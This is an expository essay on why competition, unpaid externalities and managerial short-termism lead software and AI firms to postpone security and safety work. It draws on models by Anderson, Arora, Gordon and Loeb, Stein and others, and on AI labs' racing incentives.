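# How competition and short-term incentives hold back safety and security work in software and AI

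## What gets postponed, and the three explanations for it

Software and AI companies often postpone safety and security work that they know how to do. The decision usually looks like ordinary scheduling. A team with a nearly finished product can release it on the planned date or spend another quarter removing a class of flaws that no customer has asked about. Releasing the product brings in revenue now, while waiting adds costs now and makes some attacks fail several years later, many of them on people who never bought the product. Economists, security engineers and AI researchers have offered different explanations of why teams so often keep to the release date, and these differences affect which remedies are likely to work.

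A class of flaws is a set of errors of one kind, and memory errors are a standard example in software. *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of four allied countries, illustrates them with a program that tries to read item 11 from a list of ten. Unless the programmer or the programming language blocks the request, the computer may return data from some other list. An attacker who can provoke such errors may be able to read secrets, corrupt data or run their own code. Languages such as C and C++ leave much of the blocking to the programmer, while memory-safe languages do it automatically. Memory errors accounted for about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities on record for Microsoft's products between 2006 and 2018.

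Engineers have known about the danger of memory-safety flaws for over half a century, as Lord points out in *The Urgent Need for Memory Safety in Software Products*, an essay for CISA, so ignorance does not explain the delay. In the meantime, companies trained their programmers, tested their code with random input to find errors, and shuffled the layout of memory each time a program started so that attackers could not predict where anything was. The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee (2023), a panel that advises the agency, concluded that defences such as the shuffling made attacks harder only for a time. The number of known memory-safety exploits kept growing, and 2023 was on course for a record. That number also rises with the amount of software in use and the number of people searching it for flaws, so it does not show how much worse things would have been without the defences. But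 the flaws plainly persisted despite them, and the committee wanted a strategy that defeats the whole class of flaws.

### The work and its invisible benefit

Removing the class is an example of *long-horizon work*, which is safety or security work that a firm pays for now but that brings benefits years later, often to people outside the firm. In software, this includes rewriting old code in a memory-safe language, shipping products with protective settings on by default, and isolating systems from one another. Isolation means breaking an application into parts and restricting what each part can reach, so that an attacker who captures one part must still break out of it to reach the others. CISA notes that every such partition makes the code more complex and that a phone can support only a limited number. A product is *secure by design* when its makers have built it so that whole classes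 of flaw cannot arise, instead of finding and patching flaws after release.

The work that gets postponed at AI companies includes alignment research, which tries to make a model use its abilities in line with human intentions, and interpretability research, which tries to find out why a model produced a given output. It also includes thorough testing before release and protection of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that largely determine what the model does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts with an advisory panel from over 30 countries, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief who copies the weights gets most of what that money bought without paying for it.

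The two lists differ in how certain the postponed work is to succeed. A company that postpones a memory-safe rewrite knows the rewrite would work, but interpretability research is a gamble. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output, and that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. So the criticism that companies know what to do but fail to do it is fully true for much of software security, but only partly true for AI.

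Safety and security also differ, though people often use the words interchangeably. An AI system is safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction, and secure if it withstands technical interference such as a cyberattack or theft. A chatbot that gives an honest user dangerous medical advice is unsafe even if nobody has attacked it, while a safe model on a badly guarded server is insecure. Poor security can also make a system unsafe, since a thief who has the model's weights can try to remove its safeguards.

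The benefits of all this postponed work are invisible. If a product goes five years without a disaster, the engineers who did the preventive work cannot show that it made the difference, because perhaps no one attacked. Repenning and Sterman (2001) make this point in the title of their paper, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. They studied why most companies get little from quality programmes that succeed dramatically at a few. They concluded that the results had little to do with the technique itself and depended on how a new programme interacts with the physical, economic, social and psychological structures of the organisation. Their subject was process improvement in general, not software security, but in both cases the cost of prevention appears in a budget while its success is not recorded anywhere.

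### Three explanations

Work with an invisible benefit is easy to postpone, but that doesn't explain who finds it worthwhile to postpone it, or why. People give three explanations and often conflate them.

One explanation is that buyers do not pay for safety. This is partly because of *information asymmetry*, which means that the seller knows more about a product's quality than the buyer can check. A company choosing between two accounting programs can easily compare their prices but cannot see which has the worse memory flaws. The gap is wider in AI, because developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and often disclose little of it. Even buyers who can see the difference may have no reason to pay for it, because the harm may be an *externality*, a cost or benefit of a firm's decision that falls on others. For example, when criminals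 use a hijacked home camera to attack a hospital, neither the camera's maker nor its owner pays for the damage. Ross Anderson, the Cambridge security engineer, combined these points with the rewards of early release in an influential economic argument about software markets.

Some expert opinion suggests that AI has the same problem. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts over three rounds who was most vulnerable to AI risks and who was most responsible for dealing with them. The experts named users and other affected people as the most vulnerable, and the developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, as the most responsible. These are judgements, not measurements of who has lost what, but they fit the pattern that an externality would produce.

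Another explanation, internal to the firm, is that owners and boards judge managers too soon. *Short-termism* means giving near-term results more weight than the firm's own long-run value would justify. An example is a head of engineering who cancels a three-year rewrite because his bonus depends on this year's sales, even though the rewrite would have saved the company more than it cost. A manager who turns down work that would never have repaid the firm may be doing harm, but he is not being short-termist.

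The third explanation is that developers who delay lose ground to rivals. A *first-mover advantage* is the lasting gain in customers, standards or capital that goes to whoever releases first. For example, a bank's programmers may build their routines around the first coding assistant they are given and not want to learn another. A *race* is competition in which each developer's gain depends on releasing before the others, so one developer's speed puts pressure on the rest. Two AI laboratories might each cut a month of testing because each expects the other to release first. Researchers use formal race models to work out when this happens and how severe it is.

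The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed rated the severity of "competitive dynamics", meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, at an average of 3.49 on a five-point scale, tied for the highest of the 24 risks. They estimated a 16.6 percent chance that, if companies and governments carried on as usual, such a race would cause a catastrophe within five years, for example more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues warn that such figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The high rating also doesn't show how much of the work that companies now postpone is postponed because of racing.

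### What each explanation predicts

The three answers concern different terms in one calculation. Let *c* be the cost of the work today and *b* the benefit that eventually comes back to the firm. Let *w* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that managers give to a benefit so far off, and *d* the business that rivals take during the delay. The firm does the work if

*w* × *b* > *c* + *d*.

Some invented figures may help. The work costs $2 million and saves $5 million five years from now. Managers who discount the future at 10 percent a year give that saving a weight of 0.62, so it is worth $3.1 million today. With no rivals to worry about, they go ahead. Now change one thing at a time:

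- If $3 million of the saving goes to customers and strangers who do not pay for it, the firm's own share is worth only $1.2 million today, and the managers drop the work.
- If the managers discount at 30 percent, because their bonuses arrive long before the saving does, the full $5 million is worth $1.3 million to them, and they drop it.
- If rivals would take $1.5 million of business during the delay, the bill comes to $3.5 million, and they drop it.

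The three firms look the same from outside, but the one with impatient managers would be richer if it did the safety and security work. In the other two, the managers are right that postponing the work is better for their company. When buyers won't pay for the work, other people bear the loss. If the problem is that rivals would take advantage of a delay, every firm might be glad to do the work if all the others had to do it too.

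Official appeals to executives tend to blur this. CISA tells them that moving to memory-safe languages would bring "long-term dividends", but claims only that these would cover some of the upfront cost. If the dividends do not cover all of it, making managers more patient will not be enough to get companies to switch.

To tell the explanations apart, we need firms for which one term changes while the others stay roughly the same. Three kinds are useful: a monopolist, a privately held firm whose owners can wait for returns, and a firm whose market has a *common rule*, a limit that binds every competitor at once so that none falls behind by obeying it.

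| If the cause is that... | a monopolist | a private firm with patient owners | a firm under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| buyers do not pay for safety | postpones the work as much as others do, or more | postpones it as much as a listed firm does | does what inspectors check and little else |
| boards judge managers too soon | postpones it if its managers face the usual deadlines | does more of it than a listed firm does | does what the rule requires now and postpones the rest |
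| rivals punish delay | does the work | postpones it as much as a listed firm does | does the work and welcomes the rule |

None of these tests is clean. A monopolist may still fear competition from a newcomer. It may also be rich enough to afford work that a struggling firm would cut, or so sure of its customers that a scandal would not hurt it. A private firm is not always patient, since investors will judge a start-up that has to raise money again next year as early as they would any listed company. Obeying a common rule proves very little by itself, because a law can force firms to do the work whatever their reason for avoiding it. It is more revealing to look at what a firm does beyond the rule and whether it wanted the rule in the first place. Even then, a common rule cannot separate impatient managers from indifferent buyers, so we have to compare firms with different kinds of owners.

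More than one explanation can be true, and the one about rivals depends partly on the one about buyers. If customers could see how safe a product was and would pay for safety, a firm that delayed its release to do the work would win back some of what it lost by waiting. A firm that delays can therefore lose the most to rivals when buyers cannot tell what the delay was for.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two of the three explanations. Bengio and colleagues write that market dynamics may create a mismatch between companies' incentives and the level of risk reduction that would be best for society. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many of the harms fall on third parties, such as the victims of sexual images made with AI without their consent. Firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may also fall behind firms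 that put speed first, since a developer that holds back a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. Governments can face the same pressure. The report groups these problems with unclear legal liability under the heading of market failures, and that discussion does not mention the third explanation, managers' time horizons. Bengio and colleagues say only that firms "may" face these disadvantages, and they do not estimate how much safety work is dropped as a result.

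Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues find "limited evidence on their long-term effectiveness" and cite a study in which companies kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. Voluntary measures are a poor substitute for a common rule because any firm can drop them when a rival pulls ahead. Some places have binding rules for advanced AI, including the European Union's AI Act and a California transparency law, but Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to say in detail how these will affect what companies do. No such rule covers both of the leading countries, the United States and China. The chief executives of some AI companies have called for *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing or pausing gains in AI capability so that safety work can catch up. However, the summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September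 2026 produced no agreement to slow down, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, and Anthropic, one of those companies, wants any slowdown to preserve America's lead over China.

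## Why software markets reward early release over secure design

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, presented in 2001, Anderson argued that vendors who released insecure products were often acting rationally. At the time, cynics blamed insecure software on Bill Gates's character, and security consultants blamed clients who wanted only as much protection as could be provided in a week for $10,000. Anderson's argument starts from three features of information technology markets.

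The first copy of a program may cost millions to produce, while later copies cost almost nothing. If two firms sell interchangeable programs, they can keep undercutting each other until the price approaches the cost of one more copy and neither recovers its development costs. Programs also become more valuable as more people use them, which economists call a network effect. When developers began to expect the PC to outsell the Mac, they wrote programs for the PC first. The wider choice of programs attracted more buyers to the PC, and those buyers attracted more developers.

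The remaining feature is the cost of switching. A company that changes its accounting software has to convert its files and retrain its staff, so it will put up with a somewhat worse or more expensive product to avoid the move. In economic theory, a vendor's customer base is worth roughly what it would cost all the customers to switch. If a million customers would each have to spend $200 to switch, the vendor can charge them up to $200 million more in total than a rival with an equally good product before switching would save them money.

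Any of these features can produce a dominant firm, and software markets often have all of them. A vendor that takes the lead tends to pull further ahead, so a few months at the start may determine which vendor dominates for years.

Security work delays release. It also annoys developers, whose add-on products attract users to a platform such as an operating system. Access controls, for example, restrict what each program may do, which gives developers more rules to work around. Windows 95 and 98 shipped with little security. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with administrator privileges, which made the controls largely irrelevant. *Security Economics* (Anderson, 2012), a later history of the field, attributes this to Microsoft's need to please developers at least as much as users to beat the Mac and IBM's OS/2, rather than to careless engineers.

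Anderson summed up the resulting policy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". A hypothetical example shows why this can be profitable. Suppose the eventual winner of a market will earn $500 million, and secure design would delay a firm's product by six months and cut its chance of winning from 60 to 40 percent. The delay would cost the firm $100 million on average. If the firm releases now, it may have to spend $30 million rebuilding the product for version 3, but only if it wins the market. Even if secure design would cost only $10 million at the outset, releasing now earns the firm more on average.

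Anderson's argument that it is rational to put early release ahead of secure design is weaker where being early matters less. Google succeeded without being the first search engine, and a payroll program for dentists gains little value when more dentists use it. Anderson claimed only that the policy was rational in "many markets", and he acknowledged that economists dispute parts of the theory of network effects. He supported his case with examples rather than statistics.

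Firms can do security engineering when it serves them. Printer companies, for example, began building cryptographic checks into laser printers that cut the resolution from 1,200 dots per inch to 300 when a customer used a competitor's toner cartridge. *Information Security Economics*, a survey of the field by Anderson and Moore, describes a similar pattern among platform vendors, who start with too little security and, once they dominate, may add more than users need, in a form designed to make leaving harder.

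### What buyers cannot check

Anderson used the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" to explain why a vendor can't win the race by advertising a safer product, since network effects don't account for this. Suppose 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or lemons, worth $1,000 each are for sale, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. The owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only lemons remain on the market, and once buyers notice this, the price falls to $1,000.

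Security products have the same problem. Anderson and Moore point out that if customers cannot tell a good antivirus program from a bad one, they may as well buy the one that costs $10 instead of the one that costs $20. The vendor of the better program then cannot recover what it spent to improve it. In some cases the vendor doesn't know how secure its own software is either, which Anderson and Moore consider even worse than a lemons market. The seller of a good used car can offer a warranty with some confidence, but a software vendor that has worked hard on security may still be unsure what level of security it could promise.

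Independent inspection is an obvious remedy, but it works badly if the vendor pays for it. Under the Orange Book, an older American scheme, the government evaluated products it intended to use. Under its successor, the Common Criteria, the vendor hires the evaluator. Anderson argued that this encourages vendors to look for the evaluator who asks the fewest questions. He had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and thought the scheme had not performed satisfactorily in any of them, though one would expect to find failures among disputed cases. Corporate buyers may not push for better evidence, because a manager who chooses a famous supplier is unlikely to lose his job when the product fails.

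Software buyers can judge quality better than the buyers in Akerlof's model. They can read about published flaws, and some large customers can test products themselves. Researchers have also proposed markets for newly discovered flaws, where prices would indicate how secure a program is. If a flaw in one program sells for $1,000 and a comparable flaw in another sells for $100,000, the second program is probably harder to break. Anderson and Moore report that two firms were already buying flaws, but neither published its prices, so customers couldn't use them to compare products.

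### Cheap patches

A software vendor that finds a flaw after release can usually write one patch and distribute copies at almost no cost, while a car maker that finds a fault in a million cars must repair all of them. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) built an economic model of this difference in *Sell First, Fix Later*. Because writing a patch costs about the same for a thousand users as for a million, it makes sense to release the product early, let the market grow, and then fix the flaws for everyone at once. The better a firm is at patching, the earlier it can profitably release. In the version published in 2006, they also find that a software monopolist releases a product with more bugs than a monopolist selling physical goods at comparable cost, but spends more on support afterwards.

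In Arora and colleagues' model, a monopolist releases software later than would be best for society, and with fewer bugs. This is the model's main result for a monopolist, though people often cite the model as proof that vendors release too soon. The monopolist probably waits because its high price keeps some customers away, leaving it fewer users over whom to spread the cost of patching and less reason to rely on it. The 2003 version adds a competing firm and finds that the firm whose product offers customers more value always releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers get to use it sooner and receive better support.

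A buggy early release may still be good for users if a later patch repairs the harm. That is a reasonable assumption for a bug that crashes a spreadsheet, but less so for a security flaw, because attackers may find it before the vendor does and may keep using it against people who have not installed the patch. Some patches also fail. Hurley (2022) reported that 10 to 20 percent of the bugs bought by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that pays researchers for newly found flaws, came from faulty or incomplete patches. Researchers seek out bad patches because they are a promising place to find flaws, so the figure doesn't measure the share of all patches that fail. Dustin Childs, who spoke for the programme, said that companies would rather put their engineers on the next version than maintain the last one.

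Even good patches leave a defender at a statistical disadvantage. Anderson imagined a program with a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests the program for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender with 10 million hours a year will find about 10,000, or 1 percent of the total, so there is a 99 percent chance that the defender has missed the attacker's bug. (Anderson gave the defender 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, ten times what his assumptions imply, so he understated his case.) The defender does much better by removing many bugs at once. If half the dangerous ones are stack overflows, a common type of memory error, a new compiler might eliminate them all.

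The calculation assumes that attackers and defenders find different bugs at random, which is too pessimistic for at least some software. Anderson and Moore cite research on an open-source operating system, which found that different people tended to rediscover the same flaws and that reports of new flaws in the system's unchanged core declined over six years. Patching improves a product whose code is otherwise left alone, but a vendor that keeps adding code for the next version loses part of that gain. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared flaws shared by different numbers of vendors and found that competition also affects how quickly patches arrive.

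### Three months' delay

The effect of all this on a single decision is easier to see with numbers, which are again invented. A vendor could remove a class of flaws by delaying its release for three months. The delay would cost it $20 million in sales, nearly all of it profit because extra copies cost so little, and would save its customers $60 million in expected losses from attacks. If the vendor bears a share *s* of those losses, it gains from delaying when

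*s* × $60 million > $20 million,

that is, when *s* is more than one third. A vendor that bears 10 percent of the losses would save itself $6 million by giving up $20 million of sales, so it ships early.

The vendor might bear losses through refunds, lost repeat business or, where the law allows, lawsuits. Customers could also pay it to prevent those losses. They would pay up to $60 million for the improvement if they could verify it, and the vendor would then delay release even if it had no liability. The lemons problem matters so much because it prevents this payment.

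The vendor's $20 million loss is not necessarily a loss to society. If customers buy an equally useful program from a rival instead, the rival gains what the vendor loses and the customers still have their software. The delay then prevents $60 million of losses and costs society little beyond the engineers' time, but the vendor, which loses $20 million, still has good reason to refuse it.

Two changes to this example would weaken the case for delay. If the rival's program has the same flaws, customers who switch to it will suffer the same attacks, so the delay will save much less than $60 million. If there is no rival, customers must do without the product for three months. If that use is worth $70 million in total, releasing early is also the right decision for society, even though the vendor chose it for its own reasons.

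A vendor that bears more of the losses from defects may still release its software earlier. *Patching the Cloud*, a 2015 modelling paper, compares vendors whose customers run the software on their own machines with vendors who run it themselves and sell access over the internet. In the model, the second kind of vendor bears a larger share of the cost of defects, yet it releases earlier, with more defects, and fixes a smaller proportion of them. This does not contradict the example above, where only the vendor's share of the losses changes. Moving software to the vendor's own machines changes the whole business, and in the model it brings the vendor a larger profit despite the extra costs. The vendor therefore loses more by delaying release.

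### How much security is worth buying

The delay example offers only two choices, but most security budgets can be larger or smaller. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect something like a customer list. Let *L* be the potential loss, which is the damage from a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one. Let *v* be the chance that an attempt succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security. The expected loss is then *vL*. Spending an amount *z* lowers the chance of success from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*), so the firm's net benefit is

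[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*.

A firm should keep spending on security until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar reduces the probability of a breach, but by less than the one before, and that no finite amount makes the information perfectly safe. For two broad families of functions relating spending to the probability of a breach, they proved that the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss.

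A simple case shows where the number comes from. Suppose spending reduces the chance of a breach exponentially, so that *S* = *v*e⁻ᵏᶻ, where *k* measures how effective each dollar is. Setting the benefit of the last dollar equal to one dollar gives

*z* = ln(*kvL*) / *k*.

Dividing by *vL* gives the share of the expected loss that the firm should spend. With *x* = *kvL*, that share is ln(*x*)/*x*, which peaks at 1/e when *x* = e.

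A firm with an expected loss of $10 million should spend $2.3 million on security if the first $1 million would cut the chance of a breach by 63 percent, because by then it has removed most of the danger. If the first $1 million would cut the chance by only 14 percent, the firm should spend $2.7 million and accept most of the risk. Optimal spending peaks at about $3.7 million, when the first $1 million cuts the chance by 24 percent. If $1 million would cut the chance by less than about 10 percent, the firm should spend nothing. Gordon and Loeb similarly concluded that the most vulnerable information may be so expensive to protect that a firm does better to concentrate on moderately vulnerable information.

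The 37 percent figure has become a rule of thumb, but it depends heavily on the shape of *S*. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed cases that meet all the original conditions but where the best amount to spend approaches 50 percent of the expected loss. When he relaxed a technical condition on the curve's smoothness, the best amount could approach 100 percent. However, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016) note in *Investing in Cybersecurity* that mathematicians have extended the original bound to a much larger set of functions. Nobody has shown that any of these functions describes a real firm's defences.

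Willemson's exceptions, which are particularly relevant to secure design, assume that a fixed sum removes the threat completely. In the extreme case, each dollar brings about the same benefit until the threat is gone, and further spending brings none. Rewriting a program in a memory-safe language may be closer to this than to a defence with steadily diminishing returns, since it eventually removes a whole class of flaws. A manager who limits such a project to 37 percent of the expected loss may stop it too early.

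The bound also leaves out much of what makes security a public concern. The model counts only the firm's own losses. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses because they assumed that the firm cares only about average outcomes, an assumption that is unrealistic when one event could ruin it. They also excluded first-mover advantages by treating all decisions and outcomes as simultaneous.

Externalities can cut a firm's security spending by a larger proportion than they cut its losses. In the peak case, the total expected loss is $10 million and the firm's best budget is $3.7 million. If half of that loss falls on others, the firm counts only $5 million, and its best budget drops to about $1.1 million, less than a third of the original. If the firm bears less than 37 percent of the loss, its best budget is zero. A regulator who sees a firm spending little on security therefore cannot tell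 from the amount alone whether protection is ineffective or the losses fall on others.

### What investors punish

Researchers use models to work out what firms would do if certain costs were large or small, and they can use stock prices to roughly estimate one of those costs, the cost of being late. In an event study, they compare a company's stock return around an announcement with the return they would have expected from movements in the wider market, and treat the difference as investors' estimate of what the news will cost the company.

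In *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm*, Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 firms that announced they would miss a promised release date. On average, these firms lost 5.25 percent of their market value, or $119.3 million in 1991 dollars. The competitiveness of the industry and the firm's size and diversification helped predict how its share price would move. The sample included firms outside software, but Singhal told Georgia Tech that software and hardware firms are especially exposed because their products have short lives and they face intense competition.

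The penalty fits Anderson's argument, but it does not measure how much a vendor would lose by spending three more months on security. Investors take a missed deadline as a sign that something has gone wrong inside the company, so it probably costs the vendor more than a later date planned from the start. The figure also leaves out how investors react to insecure products. If they marked a vendor down just as heavily for releasing one, shipping early would be no safer for its share price.

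Software makers probably face a lighter penalty for insecurity because attacks often hit their users instead of them. If thieves rob a retailer through a flaw in a database program, the retailer's shares may fall, but the database vendor bears none of that loss unless the retailer sues or changes supplier.

### How much insecurity is efficient

Some economists would object that some insecurity is efficient. Perfect security would cost more than the attacks it prevented, and customers may prefer a useful program with some flaws today to a better one next year. The models support this objection in principle. In Gordon and Loeb's model, it is never best to remove all the risk. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, a monopolist removes too many bugs before release, and in *Patching the Cloud*, a vendor that runs its own software may leave fewer defects after patching than would be efficient.

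Anderson's argument requires only that the level of security that is best for the vendor be lower than the level that is best for everyone, which need not be perfect. This will usually be true if other people bear much of the loss and cannot pay the vendor to prevent it. Anderson repeats the economist Hal Varian's example of a computer owner who might gladly pay $100 for software that protects her from attack but is unlikely to pay even $1 to stop criminals from using her machine to attack Amazon.

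Nobody has measured the whole gap between the two amounts, but some of the losses that fall on others are large. Rustock, a network of hijacked computers, sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its operators about $3.5 million. The world spent about $1 billion a year fighting spam. Anderson and his colleagues concluded that the operators cost everyone else about $100 for every dollar they earned. Better software would not have prevented all of these losses, since people also install malicious programs by mistake. Anderson also thought that governments should spend more on arresting the criminals.

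## How short horizons inside a firm push out slow work

The vendors in the models above pursue long-run profit and neglect security only when investing in it would be unprofitable. But real managers sometimes reject safety work that would have made their company richer. Economists have several explanations for this, only some of which involve impatient investors.

### Discounting

A firm values money now more than money later, partly because it could invest the money in the meantime. At the 10 percent discount rate used earlier, a benefit of $100 in five years is worth $62 today, and at 25 percent it is worth $33. If the benefit takes ten years, those values drop to $39 and $11.

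A firm can reasonably require a 10 percent return if its investors could earn that elsewhere at similar risk. The requirement becomes short-termist when managers demand more than their investors do. James Poterba and Lawrence Summers (1995), in *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates*, found that large American companies required an average return of 12.2 percent after inflation, well above what shareholders had earned over the previous half-century. At that rate, $100 received in five years is worth $56 today. At 7 percent, which is closer to the long-run return on American shares, it is worth $71. Some of the difference may be sensible, since people who propose projects tend to exaggerate the benefits and a higher required return corrects for that.

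Firms should arguably use a lower discount rate for prevention than for most projects. Investors demand high returns from projects whose payoffs rise and fall with the whole economy, as sales of a new product often do. Hackers are about as likely to strike in a boom as in a slump, so the savings from security work are more like an insurance payout. If the right rate were 4 percent, a saving of $100 in five years would be worth $82 today. A firm that applies 25 percent to everything would value that saving at $33 and turn down a lot of work that was worth more than it cost.

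### Cutting what investors cannot see

Jeremy Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, considered managers who care about today's share price as well as the firm's long-run value, which they may do because they own shares or fear a takeover. Investors cannot see everything the firm spends, so they use current profits to forecast later ones. A manager can therefore raise the share price by cutting an unseen investment, even if the cut costs the firm more later.

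Stein showed that firms are tempted to cut unseen work to raise their reported profit even when investors know about the practice. Suppose every firm in an industry cuts $10 million of unseen security work each year, and investors know it. When a firm reports a profit of $100 million, they correctly work out that it would have made $90 million without the cut. Now suppose one firm keeps its security team and reports $90 million. Investors can't see the team, so they assume this firm made the usual cut too and put its underlying profit at $80 million. If shares trade at 15 times underlying profit, keeping the team has cost the firm $150 million in market value. The firm therefore makes the same cut as the others, even though this doesn't mislead investors and it will have to pay for the breaches later.

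In this model, managers cut less when they care less about the current share price, and they have no reason to cut valuable investments that investors can see. A listed company might therefore spend for a decade on data centres, which it announces publicly, while trimming work that nobody outside knows about. American accounting rules also favour spending on equipment over spending on researchers. A company that buys $100 million of servers and uses them for five years deducts about $20 million a year from its profit, but if it spends $100 million on researchers' salaries, it generally deducts the whole sum at once. The same treatment applies to researchers who make models more capable, so the rules don't favour speed over safety.

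### Paying for what can be counted

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants two things from a worker but can measure only one. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores may get better scores but less of the teaching that tests don't measure. Similarly, an engineer who receives a bonus for each launch and nothing for preventing failures will shift time from prevention to launches, and a bigger bonus will shift more. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the employer may do better to pay a flat salary if people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

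Using a measure more closely tied to security doesn't necessarily help. A bonus for each flaw fixed rewards engineers who fix 50 small flaws, while a colleague who spends the year eliminating a whole class of flaws has no fixes to count until the end.

They also propose giving the two kinds of work to different people, so that the company can reward launches strongly without drawing effort away from the other work. Many software companies have separate security teams. But the product team usually still controls the schedule, so this separation protects security work only if the security team can delay a launch.

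This explanation can apply even when everyone at a firm is patient. A family firm that plans 30 years ahead may still pay its engineers for each launch, because it can count launches.

### What firms do under pressure

In *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives, mostly at listed American companies. Eighty percent said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55 percent said they would delay a new project for the same reason, even at a small sacrifice in value. Seventy-eight percent said they would give up value for smoother earnings.

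The executives described what they would do, but people seldom make up answers that reflect badly on them. The survey had no question about security, though much security work falls under research or maintenance and would be easy to cut along with other work in those categories. How much value would be lost is less clear, because the question about delay specified a small sacrifice.

In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel matched injury records that American workplaces had sent to the federal safety regulator with the profits of their parent companies. Injury and illness rates were 5 to 15 percent higher at companies that met or barely beat analysts' forecasts than at companies that missed or comfortably beat them. Managers close to the target pushing to reach it is a more likely explanation than bad business, because if bad business were the cause,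 the companies that missed should have had the highest rates. The higher rates also coincided with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending.

The link was also stronger where a company's workers' compensation premiums depended less on its claims. Short horizons and externalities seem to reinforce each other, since pressure to meet the forecast did more harm where the firm paid less of the cost of injuries.

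Of the available studies, this one comes closest to software security, because it measures a safety failure and not just a budget. A warehouse injury appears in the company's records that year, while a neglected software flaw may do no harm until the manager has left, so the temptation to neglect safety should be greater in software. But a manager can speed up a warehouse within days, whereas cancelling one month of a three-year research project does little for this quarter's profit.

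A company first faces short-term pressure from the stock market when it goes public. Shai Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared American firms that went public with firms that filed to do so and then withdrew. Weaker firms might be more likely to withdraw, so he used the movements of the Nasdaq in the two months after each filing. A falling market makes firms more likely to withdraw but has little to do with the quality of their research. He found that going public reduced the quality of a firm's own inventions by about 40 percent, measured by how often later patents cited them, but did not reduce the number of patents. Skilled inventors left and those who stayed produced less important work, though the newly listed firms also hired new inventors and bought technology from outside.

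AI safety researchers rarely measure their success in patents, so the 40 percent figure does not apply to them, but the departures might. Interpretability research depends on a small number of specialists, and a company can't easily hire replacements the way it might buy a patent.

### The case against blaming the stock market

Mark Roe, a Harvard law professor, argues in *Missing the Target* (2022) that people greatly overstate the harm done by stock-market short-termism. American spending on research and development has risen, though it should have fallen if investors were forcing companies to abandon long-term projects. Investment in buildings and equipment has weakened, but it has also weakened in rich countries where stock markets matter less. Several of the most valuable listed companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, spend heavily on projects that take years to pay off. If one company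 drops a promising project, a start-up or a private firm can pick it up.

National totals can hide what Stein described, because a company may increase its visible research while cutting the rest. The point about start-ups also does not apply to much security work, because a start-up cannot rewrite another company's operating system the way it can develop a drug that a large company has abandoned.

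Roe's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that critics often blame short-termism for harms that are really externalities. A factory that pollutes a river may profit from doing so for 50 years, and making its owners more patient would not stop the pollution. Similarly, longer horizons would bring back only the safety work that is eventually profitable for the company that does it.

AI companies also provide an example that supports Roe's view. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed in April 2026 to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over the next ten years, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. By November it had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*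 (2026). Only 8 percent of that total falls due within a year, and the total equals about 13 years of revenue at the company's third-quarter pace. Managers and investors who could not think beyond the next quarter would not sign or fund such contracts.

Even given this evidence, AI companies may be patient about revenue but impatient about safety. A high discount rate alone cannot explain that difference, because it reduces the present value of a data centre's income in 2031 by the same proportion as the savings from preventing an accident that year. Another explanation is that a company keeps most of the income from its data centres but shares the benefit of preventing a catastrophe with everyone who would have suffered from it. If a disaster did $10 trillion of damage, the shareholders of a company worth $1.5 trillion could lose at most 15 percent of that amount. Investors can also see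 a data centre more easily than they can tell whether a model has been well tested.

Long-term contracts can add to the pressure to release products quickly. Once all the leased capacity is running, Anthropic will owe SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, about $3.1 billion a month under an agreement that runs into 2029. If it then held back a new model for three months, it would owe about $9.3 billion for that period on this contract alone, while earning nothing from the model. Managers may become less patient once the payments start than they were when they signed the lease. Anthropic has more room to wait than these figures suggest, though. The Tech Portal put its cash and short-term investments at $131.8 billion at the end of September, nearly twice what it owed on its commitments over the next 12 months.

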